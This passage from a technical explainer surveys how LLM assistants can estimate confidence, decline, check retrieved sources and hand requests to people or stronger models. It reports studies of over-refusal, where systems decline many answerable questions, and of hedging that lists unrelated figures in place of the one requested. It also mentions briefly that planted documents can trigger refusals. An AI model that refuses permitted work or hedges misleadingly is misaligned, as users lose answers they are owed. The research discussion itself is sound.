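ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested it on 15 models, including leading ones from early 2026. They wrote 200 four-option questions and kept them private. Some were unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model gave an answer and a probability, and the researchers computed the Brier score, which is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and always says 25% scores

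0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, and five of the fifteen models scored worse than the random guesser.

That comparison is harsher than it looks, because the Brier score also depends on a model's accuracy. A model that gives a probability of 70% every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.21, worse than the guesser. But no calibrated model can score above 0.25, so Flash-Lite's score does show serious miscalibration. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, which leaves few useful thresholds to choose from.

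Poorly calibrated confidence ratings can still rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), models forecast football results and rated their confidence in each forecast. Accuracy rose from 49.8% in the least confident group to 73.1% in the most confident, although the ratings couldn't be read as probabilities. A developer should treat a reported "90%" as a score to check against real outcomes.

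### Agreement between repeated answers

Kalai and colleagues tested a consistency check that compared two answers to the same question. Software can compare more answers, but generating ten takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

Comparing the text directly would treat "by 31 March" and "before the end of March" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning. A language model trained to judge inference compares them in pairs, and two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. The score is then −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of samples in each group. Suppose the assistant answers the parental-leave question ten times, and five answers mean the end of March, three mean June and two mean that leave doesn't carry over. The entropy is

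−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03.

Ten matching answers would give 0 and ten different ones 2.30. High entropy is a reason to decline.

Low entropy is much weaker evidence, because a model can be wrong in the same way every time. If the search step keeps returning last year's handbook, the assistant will give last year's rule in all ten samples. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent when 15 samples all match the model's standard answer in meaning. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but just as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

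The researchers then measured how well different signals separate right answers from each kind of error. The figures are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance, and each range covers four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's probability that its answer is "True" | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
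| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier reading the model's activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail in the last column, since Tan and colleagues defined those errors by perfect agreement across samples. The drop in the other rows is more informative, because token probabilities and the model's own verdict don't use repeated samples and still did much worse on errors that repeat. A model that is consistently wrong tends to look confident on any external measure, and even its internal activations are a weaker sign of error.

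Reasoning seems to make this worse. In Althoubi's comparison, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. For the larger Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test, the probability of a match rose from 0.59 to 0.77. Reasoning also made errors rarer, so voting between samples didn't become less useful overall. But when a reasoning model errs, its samples are less likely to disagree, which makes the error harder to detect. Althoubi also reports a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1, an older model, was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where its agreement was above 0.8. That figure is rough because the students who ran the tests did not log the exact model version.

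### A second model as judge

Different models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. That is why the last row of the table improves on the one above it. The second model read the first one's answers, and a trained classifier checked the second model's activations for signs of error. This worked best when the second model was larger and from a different family.

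Most developers would use a second model more simply, by asking it whether the answer is right. That adds a model call to every request, and models used as judges also make mistakes, such as accepting long wrong answers. The 9.6% figure also comes from a single pair of models. Two models that learned the same popular misconception, or were given the same outdated handbook, will give the same wrong answer.

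### Self-questioning on current models

Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, built an abstention system called chain-of-self-questioning on the model's stated confidence. The model lists the pieces of information it needs to answer a question, then scores from 0 to 1 how well it can support each one. If the average reaches a threshold, the model answers from the pieces that passed. Otherwise it abstains. The process takes three prompts instead of one.

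Şenol tried it on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, with 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In the baseline, models were instructed to reason and then pick an option. With a threshold of 0.90, the models answered 87.6% of the questions on average, and wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions. Selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, fell from 13.1% to 10.3%.

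About 69% of the abstentions replaced answers that the baseline got right. This is not necessarily a fault, since Chow's rule also rejects mostly right answers when the threshold is high, and abstaining at random would have replaced right answers 87% of the time. The models' share of right answers fell by about 8 percentage points and their share of wrong answers by 4, so the method is worthwhile only if an error does more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good. The trade-off was worse for GPT-5.5, whose share of right answers fell by about 6 points and share of wrong answers by just under 2.

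TruthfulQA may be a poor test of this. Eight of the eleven models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, had baseline accuracies between 88% and 90%, so the questions barely distinguish strong models from weak ones. The baseline also had no way to abstain, so it is impossible to tell whether listing the needed information helped or whether asking for a single confidence score would have done as well.

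Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 reduced coverage by less than one point, because the models' scores were bunched together, but raising it to 0.90 reduced coverage by another six points. The same 0.90 threshold gave quite different results on 300 short factual questions from Natural Questions, where five models wrote their own answers. A third of the answers that passed were wrong, though the method still helped, since the baseline got 41% wrong. Şenol warns against reading the threshold as a probability. To find out what error rate it gives, a developer has to grade some answers.

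### Setting a threshold on graded answers

The company collects real requests, runs them through the system, and has people grade the answers. It uses part of the sample to draw the risk-coverage curve and pick a threshold, then checks the threshold on a part it has not used.

Suppose the check finds no errors in 300 accepted answers. If the true error rate among accepted answers were e, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − e)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

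e = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If a company checks 300 answers and finds no errors, it can put the true error rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the rate were 1% or more, 300 answers would all be correct less than 5% of the time. A single error in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without an error.

The calculation holds only if future requests resemble the sample and the company set the threshold before the check. The second condition is easy to violate. In the table of ten answers, a threshold of 0.92 gives no errors because I saw the first error at 0.90 and set the threshold just above it, which anyone could do with any data.

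A company that wants to try 20 thresholds on the same graded answers can make each test stricter, allowing a bad threshold a 0.25% chance of passing by luck instead of 5%. The chance that any bad threshold passes is then still at most 5%, but each threshold needs about 600 error-free answers to pass instead of 300.

### Conformal and risk-control methods

Statisticians have general methods for this kind of guarantee. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) survey some of them in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, including *Learn then Test*, which tests candidate thresholds and controls the risk with high probability. The 300-answer calculation is a simple case. An early application to neural networks, *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, let a user set a risk level for an image classifier, which then rejected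 as many images as necessary to meet it.

Conformal methods rely on ranks instead. If 99 past requests and one new request are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the hundred is equally likely, then the new request's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 5% chance of being among the top five, whatever the model or the distribution of scores. Conformal risk control extends this from ranks to average losses, provided the loss changes in only one direction as the threshold rises.

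A guarantee may limit a different error rate from the one users see, so it is worth checking which one it covers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that conformal abstention limits wrong answers as a share of all requests. If that limit is 4% and the system answers only a fifth of its requests, up to one in five of its answers could be wrong.

Selective risk is harder to control because lowering the threshold can either raise or reduce it, as the table shows. Wang and colleagues construct an exact example in which lowering the threshold as far as the graded data allow pushes the risk above its target, even though future requests come from the same source as the graded ones. Their remedy starts from a cautious threshold certified on separate data, then lowers it to allow a limited number of additional answers.

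The limit leaves little room to answer more requests. Suppose the target error rate is 10%, and the cautious threshold answers half of all requests and gets 4% of those answers wrong. The spare margin is 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.04), or 3% of requests, which is 30 out of 1,000 graded requests. In the worst case every extra answer is wrong and uses up 0.9 of a request from that margin. The threshold can therefore move past only 33 more requests (ignoring a tiny correction), which raises coverage from 50% to about 53%. The guarantee is also an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so the particular threshold a company gets may do worse.

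### Stopping a reasoning model early

In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the conformal idea to models that notice a question is flawed but keep reasoning. They compiled 102 phrases, like "impossible to determine", that are typical of reasoning about unanswerable maths problems. Every 250 tokens, software measures the density of these phrases in the model's reasoning and stops the model if the density passes a threshold. The system can then decline or ask for the missing detail.

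Setting the threshold requires only answerable problems, which is convenient because companies can't foresee all the ways users will ask flawed questions. The researchers recorded the highest density in each piece of reasoning, sorted these values, and put the threshold near the top, so that a new answerable problem would rarely exceed it. A second version of the rule uses how quickly the phrases arrive. It relies on an approximation from the theory of random arrivals and has no exact guarantee.

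The team set the thresholds for 12 open reasoning models on GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems, and tested those thresholds on four other datasets. Only the first, GSM-MC, contains GSM8K problems. Each cell below gives the share of answerable problems stopped by mistake, then the share of unanswerable ones stopped.

| Signal | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of reasoning | 4.5% / 32% | 0.6% / 9% | 20.7% / 62% | 12.9% / 40% |
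| Confidence from token probabilities | 5.1% / 37% | 2.1% / 19% | 16.7% / 62% | 20.2% / 53% |
| Spread of possible answers | 4.8% / 45% | 1.3% / 15% | 19.4% / 55% | 2.6% / 15% |
| Phrases, conformal rule | 5.4% / 71% | 5.5% / 49% | 3.2% / 73% | 2.6% / 75% |
| Phrases, arrival rule | 3.8% / 70% | 2.9% / 47% | 1.1% / 71% | 0.8% / 66% |

On GSM-MC, every rule stopped about 5% of answerable problems or fewer. When the problems changed, the first three signals wrongly stopped up to a fifth of the answerable ones. The length rule failed because MiP and MMLU problems take longer to solve, so ordinary reasoning exceeded a limit set using shorter problems.

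The first four rows all use conformal thresholds, so the conformal guarantee doesn't explain why their results differ. The guarantee no longer applied to any of them once the problems stopped resembling GSM8K. The phrases still worked because their density on answerable problems changed less, but there is no mathematical guarantee that this will be true of the next set. MiP also has only 52 problems.

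The phrase rules still worked better than adding "Answer only if you are confident" to the prompt, which left abstention on unanswerable problems at 12% or less in every set. The rules also cut the text written on those problems by 38% to 70%. But they can catch only doubts that the model writes down, so they miss wrong answers it reaches without expressing any doubt.

### When the requests change

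A company's requests often change, for instance when it opens an office abroad. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested the effect of changing the language, using questions in English and several African languages. For each of seven models, the researchers measured the share of questions it could answer in an African language without exceeding its English error rate.

They then recalibrated the scores separately for each language using Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to actual accuracy. The stated confidence became more accurate, but the share of questions the models could answer at that error rate did not change. Platt scaling changes the scores but not their order, so the risk-coverage curve stays the same. A company can grade answers in the new language to find where to set the threshold, but for its model to answer more questions at the same risk,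 it needs a signal that more reliably ranks right answers above wrong ones in that language.

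## Declining when no source supports an answer

A confidence score estimates from a model's behaviour whether an answer is right. When an assistant answers from documents, software can also compare the answer with the text it came from. Suppose again that an employee asks whether unused parental leave carries over, and that the company's assistant checks its sources thoroughly. The request goes through five steps, each of which can let a guess pass.

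| Step | What happens | How a guess gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Software fetches the passages most similar to the question | The closest passage covers annual leave, not parental leave |
| Judge the passages | A model decides whether they contain enough to answer | It mistakes a related passage for an answer |
| Draft | A model writes a reply from the passages | It fills the gap with what employers usually do |
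| Check | A model looks for each claim in the passages | It accepts "ten days" because the annual-leave passage mentions ten days |
| Release, trim or decline | Software sends the reply, cuts the unsupported claims, or declines | The rule tolerates some unsupported claims |

Many systems only search and draft, so nothing stands between a poor search and the user.

### Three ways a search can fail

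The assistant should search again if the handbook has a carry-over rule that the search missed, but decline if the company never wrote one, because more searching won't help. The search may also return related passages that don't answer the question, such as the rule for annual leave. This often accompanies one of the other two failures, because a search that ranks passages by similarity returns the closest ones even when they are poor matches. The model receives only those passages, which don't show whether a better one exists.

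A search that misses the right document can cause false abstentions as well as guesses. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a test in which models received the top five results from a single search. Qwen3.6 declined 74.9% of questions, compared with 22.6% when it had no documents, and its overall score fell. When the right document was missing, the model treated the fact as unavailable instead of trying to answer from what it had learned in training.

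*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) separates search failures from model failures by saving the retrieved text, where a product exposes it, with each failed response. If the text lacks the answer, the search failed; otherwise, the model failed to use the text. In a third of one commercial product's failures in pilot runs, the product abstained even though the search had found the answer, so a better search would not have helped. The method works only in tests, because it requires knowing the right answer.

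### Sufficient context

A live system has to judge whether its passages are sufficient without knowing the answer. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Joren, Zhang and colleagues propose a definition that makes this possible. Passages are sufficient if the information in them allows a plausible answer to the question, and insufficient if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

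Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate the difference between relevant and sufficient context with a question about the "404" error code: which laboratory housed room 404? A passage explaining that a 404 error means a missing web page is highly relevant but insufficient, while a passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient.

Context can be sufficient even if the plausible answer it supports is false. A sufficiency check will therefore accept last year's handbook as context for a question about this year's leave, although the rule in it is outdated.

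Joren and colleagues had people label 115 sets of questions and passages by whether the passages were sufficient to answer the question, then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition of "sufficient" and one worked example. It matched the human labels 93% of the time. About one in fifteen of the cases it labeled sufficient were not. The researchers also recorded how five models from 2024 responded to questions with human labels. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

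| Model | Sufficient passages | Insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 / 4.8 / 17.5 | 7.7 / 73.1 / 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

When the passages were insufficient, every model declined at least half the time, but 15% to 40% of responses were still wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave wrong answers more than a third of the time with insufficient passages, but almost never with sufficient ones. The percentages are consistent with groups of 63 and 52 questions, so small differences between models mean little.

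On standard question sets, models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the passages were insufficient. Some questions had only two possible answers, some models had learned the fact in training, and some passages supplied a fact the model lacked. A system that declined whenever the passages were insufficient would lose those correct answers. This loss matters less for the parental-leave question, because other employers' policies are no basis for stating this company's rule.

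For general questions, Joren and colleagues used a simple statistical model to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the language model's confidence, then set a threshold on the result. At some levels of coverage, accuracy on answered questions was more than 10 percentage points higher than with confidence alone. The label made no improvement for one combination of model and question set.

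### More searching, less declining

Joren and colleagues also found that models decline less often when given passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without them but only 18.6% with them. Much of that drop may be harmless, since retrieval is supposed to let a model answer more questions. More worryingly, Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma's wrong answers rose from 10.2% without passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones. But the 10.2% covers all the questions, while the 66.1% covers only those with insufficient passages, and those questions may be harder.

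Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) provide a fairer test in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. They matched unanswerable questions with similar answerable ones, 1,188 in all, and ran nine models with and without a search tool. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the average abstention rate on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. More than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The rates of the other eight fell by about 3.7 points on average.

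More searching can also make a system less likely to decline. When the researchers let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, but it abstained less and less often on unanswerable ones. Repeated searching helps find documents that the first search missed, but it can do harm when no relevant document exists.

Google now sells a system that can search repeatedly before answering. In *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, Rashtchian and Juan (2026) illustrate it with a doctor's request for a patient's discharge medication, diet and any allergic reactions. The first search finds only the medication and diet. A sufficiency check compares the request with the passages and a rough draft, finds that allergy information is missing, and prompts a new search for "rashes".

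In Google's own test, the system answered 90.1% of questions correctly even when it had to choose among four document collections. The test scored answers against known correct ones, so it doesn't show what the system does when, for example, a patient's notes never mention allergies. It could then guess "no allergic reactions" when the notes support only "none recorded".

Documents rarely state that something is unknown. The models that Xie and colleagues tested declined 89% to 99% of the time when all the relevant evidence from a search suggested that a question had no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all of it seemed to support an answer. The questions in these two groups may have differed in other ways, and adding artificial documents suggesting there was no answer raised abstention by only 3.6 points. Still, a company could write "we have no carry-over rule for parental leave"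 in its handbook, so that questions about it have a documented answer. Planted documents can also make a search-based system decline, so a refusal doesn't prove that the system is in a safe state.

### Recognising flawed passages

A missing fact is only one reason to decline. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested six: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for an opinion or prediction that can't be settled with facts. They started with two sets of 100 answerable questions and their passages, then had language models introduce flaws using 176 recipes. Each flaw came in three strengths, and a competent model should still answer at the mildest and decline at the other two.

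The researchers kept a test item only if every model in a panel approved it. This produced 1,600 items with a single source document and 1,506 with several. They then tested more than 30 models, all now superseded. Each model had to either answer or decline with a code for its reason, and a refusal counted as correct only if the code was right.

Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy on single documents, at 73.0%, but scored 36.1% with several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 led with 47.4%. Many of the errors were refusals that gave the wrong reason, rather than guesses. Models often reported missing information when the problem was ambiguity or the wrong level of detail. A wrong reason, whether given in prose or as a code beside a null value, sends staff looking for the wrong fix.

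On single documents, GPT-4o failed to decline only 4.3% of the time when it should have, but it also declined more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. The researchers had deliberately made those questions slightly unclear, so clean passages would probably lead to fewer false refusals. Models with fewer missed refusals tended to have more false ones (a correlation of −0.78). Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning improved its refusal accuracy by less than one point.

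Training a model to decline may not avoid this trade-off. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Trust-Align, a set of models trained to decline whenever the retrieved documents don't state the answer. In the 3-billion-parameter version, answer accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. Accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 50.3% to 52.2%, so the extra abstentions replaced right and wrong answers in similar proportions. The test is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align because it also accepts answers from a model's own knowledge, which Trust-Align's training discourages.

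### Checking each claim

Even when a system has good passages to draw on, its draft can contain claims that none of them supports. A program can easily check that a cited document exists, which would catch the invented citations that lawyers have submitted in court filings. But it is harder to check that the document supports the claim.

In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) describe a system that answers questions from 245 Korean policy reports. After the system drafts an answer, another model call splits it into claims and judges each one against the retrieved passages. The answer's score is the share of claims that the passages support. A score of at least 0.8 passes, and a score below 0.5 fails. In some versions, software replaces a failed answer with a fixed refusal.

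Suppose this system drafts "You get sixteen weeks of parental leave, and you can carry over ten days." The passages support the first claim but not the second, so the score is 0.5 and the software releases the whole sentence. An answer with four supported claims and one invented claim would even count as a pass. The software also releases the answer if the checker's output is garbled. Trimming would work better here, because the software could keep the sixteen weeks and add that no document covers carrying leave over. But cutting an unsupported exception can make the rest of an answer misleading.

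The researchers audited 195 claims from 20 answers by the basic version of MARO, which records the checker's verdict but never acts on it. Retrieved passages supported 79% of the claims and contradicted 10%, often because the model had misread a table. Another 5% appeared only in an earlier draft, and 3% appeared in no source. Fourteen of the 20 answers contained at least one such claim. The audit covered only answers that were more complete than a simpler system's, so these rates may not be typical.

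A guess made early in a system's process can carry through several steps into the final answer. When asked about cement plants in the Korean county of Danyang, MARO named two that appeared in none of the passages it had retrieved. Both names first appeared in a draft written during the search stage, and the model that wrote the final answer copied them.

### An instruction to decline or a gate

A developer can tell a model to decline when it lacks evidence, or can add a gate, software that blocks answers with too little support. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) compares the two approaches on GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, and two other OpenAI models, both from 2024.

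The gate computes a support deficit,

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3,

and blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. A is the share of three sampled answers that agree, P is how far the answer's wording matches the answer to a rephrased question, and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the passages.

Hintsanen wrote 50 test items, ten of each kind: answerable questions, questions with no answer in the passages, questions whose two sources conflict, questions with related passages that lack the answer, and unanswerable questions with a demand for a confident reply. Each model received all 50 items under four conditions. The table shows the share of items on which each model gave an unsupported or wrong answer.

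| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The instruction made GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o each decline one of the ten answerable questions, while the gate blocked none. The gate did poorly when sources conflicted, letting through seven of ten answers from each model. The models picked one source and used it consistently. Their answers scored at least 0.67 for A, 0.46 for P and 0.26 for C, and even those minimum values give S = 0.54, just below the cut-off. A consistent answer that repeats words from one source scores as well supported, even when another source contradicts it.

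Hintsanen concludes that getting close to zero hallucination required both safeguards, but these results only weakly support this. For GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, the combination did no better than the instruction alone, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it prevented one more error in 150 trials. The combination also takes about 22 model calls per question.

The gate did better in a second test, which had 100 questions and no passages, so declining was always correct. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini declined every question, but GPT-3.5 Turbo declined only 62%. The gate blocked 98% to 100% of answers from all three models. However, the test had no answerable questions, so it couldn't reveal false abstentions. Software that declined whenever the search returned nothing would have scored 100% without calling a model.

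### Refusing too much or hedging

The MARO study makes a similar comparison on real documents, using the open model Qwen3-14B. Khoeurn and colleagues wrote 100 questions, ten of which could not be answered from the reports, and ran each system three times. The simplest system made one search and one model call, and was told to give a fixed refusal if the passages lacked the answer. The full MARO system had no gate, and two other versions added one. Each cell in the table shows how many times the system declined, hedged and answered across the three runs.

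| System | Unanswerable (30) | Answerable (270) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple search with instruction | 30 / 0 / 0 | 55 / 0 / 215 |
| Full MARO, no gate | 0 / 24 / 6 | 0 / 2 / 268 |
| MARO with gate | 18 / 12 / 0 | 27 / 14 / 229 |
| MARO with gate and wider search | 24 / 6 / 0 | 21 / 13 / 236 |

In each run, the simple system refused all ten unanswerable questions, but also 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. Full MARO never refused outright. Asked for the city of Cheongju's 2024 budget for an on-demand bus service, it responded that the reports didn't give the figure, then listed subsidies for ordinary buses in 2019 and 2020. A reader in a hurry could easily mistake those for the requested budget.

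The gated versions fall between these extremes. With a wider search, the gate avoided 34 of the simple system's 55 false abstentions, but six refusals of unanswerable questions became hedges. These counts are based on only ten different unanswerable questions, so the rates are rough. Full MARO answered more questions than the simple system, and its answers were more complete, but it wasn't reliably more correct overall and used at least 3.4 times as many model calls.

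The value of a refusal depends on how often users ask questions that the documents can't answer. Of the simple system's 85 refusals, 55 were false, about two in three. If half of all requests were unanswerable and the system behaved the same way, only about one refusal in six would be false.

Khoeurn and colleagues attribute about half of the false refusals to the strict instruction, because the search had found at least one of the needed passages in 25 of the 55 cases. But it had found all of them in only three cases. Two thirds of the answerable questions involved comparing or combining facts, so one passage was often not enough. Unless other passages held the missing facts, many of these refusals were reasonable responses to an incomplete search, though a partial answer would have been more useful.

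Counting refusals is error-prone. The language model that graded the answers matched human reviewers on whether a response had properly declined in only 45 of 80 ratings, little better than random guessing. A simple rule that looked for the standard refusal phrase in a response of under 400 characters matched them in 67. The 80 ratings cover just 20 responses, and one reviewer accounts for eight of the rule's 13 disagreements. Even so, anyone who uses a model to measure abstention should first compare its grades with people's.

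## Passing declined requests to people or other systems

An employee who reads "none of the documents I can search covers this" still doesn't know whether parental leave carries over. After abstaining, the assistant can ask the employee a question, search again, try a stronger model, hand the request to a person, or tell the employee that it is closing the request unanswered. The first four options are listed roughly in order of the time and money they take. A question takes the employee a few seconds, another search or model call costs a little money, and a handover takes minutes of someone's work and perhaps hours of waiting. Closing the request takes the company almost no time or money, but it comes last because the employee gets no answer.

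| Next step | Worth trying when | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | The user knows the missing detail and it would change the answer | The user replies and the system still can't answer |
| Search again | A document probably has the answer but the search missed it | Loosely related passages pile up until the system stops declining |
| Try a stronger model | The question needs better reasoning or wider general knowledge | The stronger model guesses |
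| Hand over to a person | Someone knows the answer, can find it, or has the authority to decide it | The queue fills up, or the person approves a bad draft |
| Close as unanswered | Nobody within reach can answer | The user takes "I found no rule" to mean "there is no rule" |

A system does not have to go through every step. If the company never wrote a carry-over rule, only human resources can settle the matter, so the first three steps waste time.

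### Trying a stronger model

In a model cascade, a cheap model tries every request first, and the software sends any that the model declines or answers with low confidence to a stronger, more expensive model. Suppose a call to the cheap model costs 1 unit, a call to the strong one costs 20, and the cheap model keeps 70% of requests. The average cost per request is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 units, about a third of the cost of using only the strong model.

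A cascade can't correct an error that the cheap model makes confidently, because the request never reaches the second model. Tan and colleagues found that such errors are common. A cascade can also turn an abstention into a guess. If GPT-5.5 did as well on 100 requests that a cheaper model had declined as it did on AA-Omniscience, it would add 57 right answers and 37 wrong ones. With one point for each right answer, that is a net gain of 20 points if each error loses one point, but a net loss of 276 if each error loses nine. Declined requests are probably harder than average, so the real result would be worse. The last model in a cascade therefore needs its own threshold and a way to decline.

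### What escalation costs

Handing a request to a person has a price, and the price changes when the system should answer by itself. As before, a correct answer gains 1 point and an error loses L, so an answer with a probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average. Escalating scores −a, where a is its cost. The system should answer when

p − (1 − p)L > −a, so p(1 + L) > L − a, so p > (L − a)/(1 + L).

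With L = 9 and no penalty for escalating, the threshold is 0.90. If the penalty for escalating equals the gain from a correct answer (a = 1), the threshold falls to 0.80.

This rule leaves out whatever the person's answer is worth. If the person is right with probability q, escalating scores q − (1 − q)L − a, and the system should answer when

p > q − a/(1 + L).

With L = 9 and a = 1, the threshold is 0.87 for a person who is right 97% of the time and 0.60 for one who is right 70% of the time. The simpler rule gives the same threshold when the person is right 90% of the time (q = 0.9), because the expected gain from their right answers then equals the expected loss from their wrong ones.

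Both versions compare answering with escalating and leave out the option of closing the request, which scores 0. Escalating beats closing only if q is above (L + a)/(1 + L). For L = 9 and a = 0.5, the person must be right more than 95% of the time. At a = 1, escalating to a perfect expert only matches closing. Closing can also do harm. A patient whose prescription request goes unanswered may run out of medicine, and in such cases a developer should assign a penalty to closing as well.

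### Handing over where the person does better

An ordinary confidence threshold ignores how likely the person receiving the case is to be right. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which a model can output "PASS" and is trained to account for how the person downstream decides. Suppose a model is 95% likely to be right about a contract and the company's lawyer is 99% likely. If the lawyer's time is cheap enough, the model should pass the case on even though it is confident. If the model is 55% likely to be right and the lawyer 50%, passing the case on doesn't help. Madras and colleagues found that deferring made the combined system more accurate and less biased, even when the people receiving the cases were inconsistent or biased themselves.

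Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to learn this from past cases, given the right label and the expert's decision for each. The model chooses among the usual labels plus one extra label that means "defer". For each case, training tries to reduce

−log(probability of the right label) − e × log(probability of "defer"),

where e is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 if not. With enough data, the probability of the likeliest label approaches p/(1 + q) and that of "defer" approaches q/(1 + q). The model therefore defers exactly when q is greater than p. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.8, the two values are 0.33 and 0.44, so the expert gets the case.

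That version has no penalty for using the expert's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a more general formula, with one penalty when the expert is wrong and a fixed penalty for consulting the expert at all. The fixed penalty corresponds to a in the escalation rule. The method still assumes that either the model or the expert will answer. In the example where the model has a 55% chance and the lawyer 50%, the right course at L = 9 is to close the request or find another lawyer.

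Most of this research concerns classification, where every answer comes from a fixed list. For a chatbot, a developer can leave the existing models unchanged and train only the function that decides which model or person gets each request. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) calls this two-stage learning to defer. Its "experts" can be human specialists or more expensive models, so one framework can cover both handovers and cascades.

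Most methods treat a person's reliability, q, as fixed, but Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that people make more mistakes when they are tired. They gave the deferral function a record of the expert's recent results and tested it on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. It adapted better than earlier methods when the expert's reliability rose and fell. If a reviewer is right 95% of the time in the morning and 80% by late afternoon, a model that is right 85% of the time should defer in the morning and keep the late afternoon cases. This works only if someone quickly finds out whether the reviewer was right, but in medicine or human resources that may take months.

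Staff turnover is another obstacle. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) notes that much earlier work assumes the expert is the same in training and in use, and that collecting enough labels from every expert is often too expensive. It proposes estimating a new expert's decisions from a small sample of them. A company without even that much data could start with a table of who handles which topic and how often their answers later needed correcting.

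### What to hand over

A person who receives only "the assistant couldn't answer" has to start again. A useful handover contains the request, what the system tried, what is missing, and any draft, clearly marked as unverified. For the parental-leave question it might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | "Does unused parental leave carry over into next year?" |
| Tried | Two searches of the staff documents; the closest match was the rule for annual leave |
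| Missing | Any rule on carrying over parental leave |
| Draft, unverified | "You get sixteen weeks of parental leave." (Source: handbook. The carry-over part is blank.) |

The employee's own words matter because a summary written by the model can introduce a mistake. The list of searches lets the person see at once that the assistant looked in the wrong place. The draft should leave the gap blank rather than fill it with "ten days", since a plausible figure is easy to approve.

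The system should also say who now has the question and when the employee can expect a reply. Once human resources has answered, somebody should add the rule to the handbook. Otherwise the system will have to pass on the same question the next time an employee asks it.

### When the queue is full

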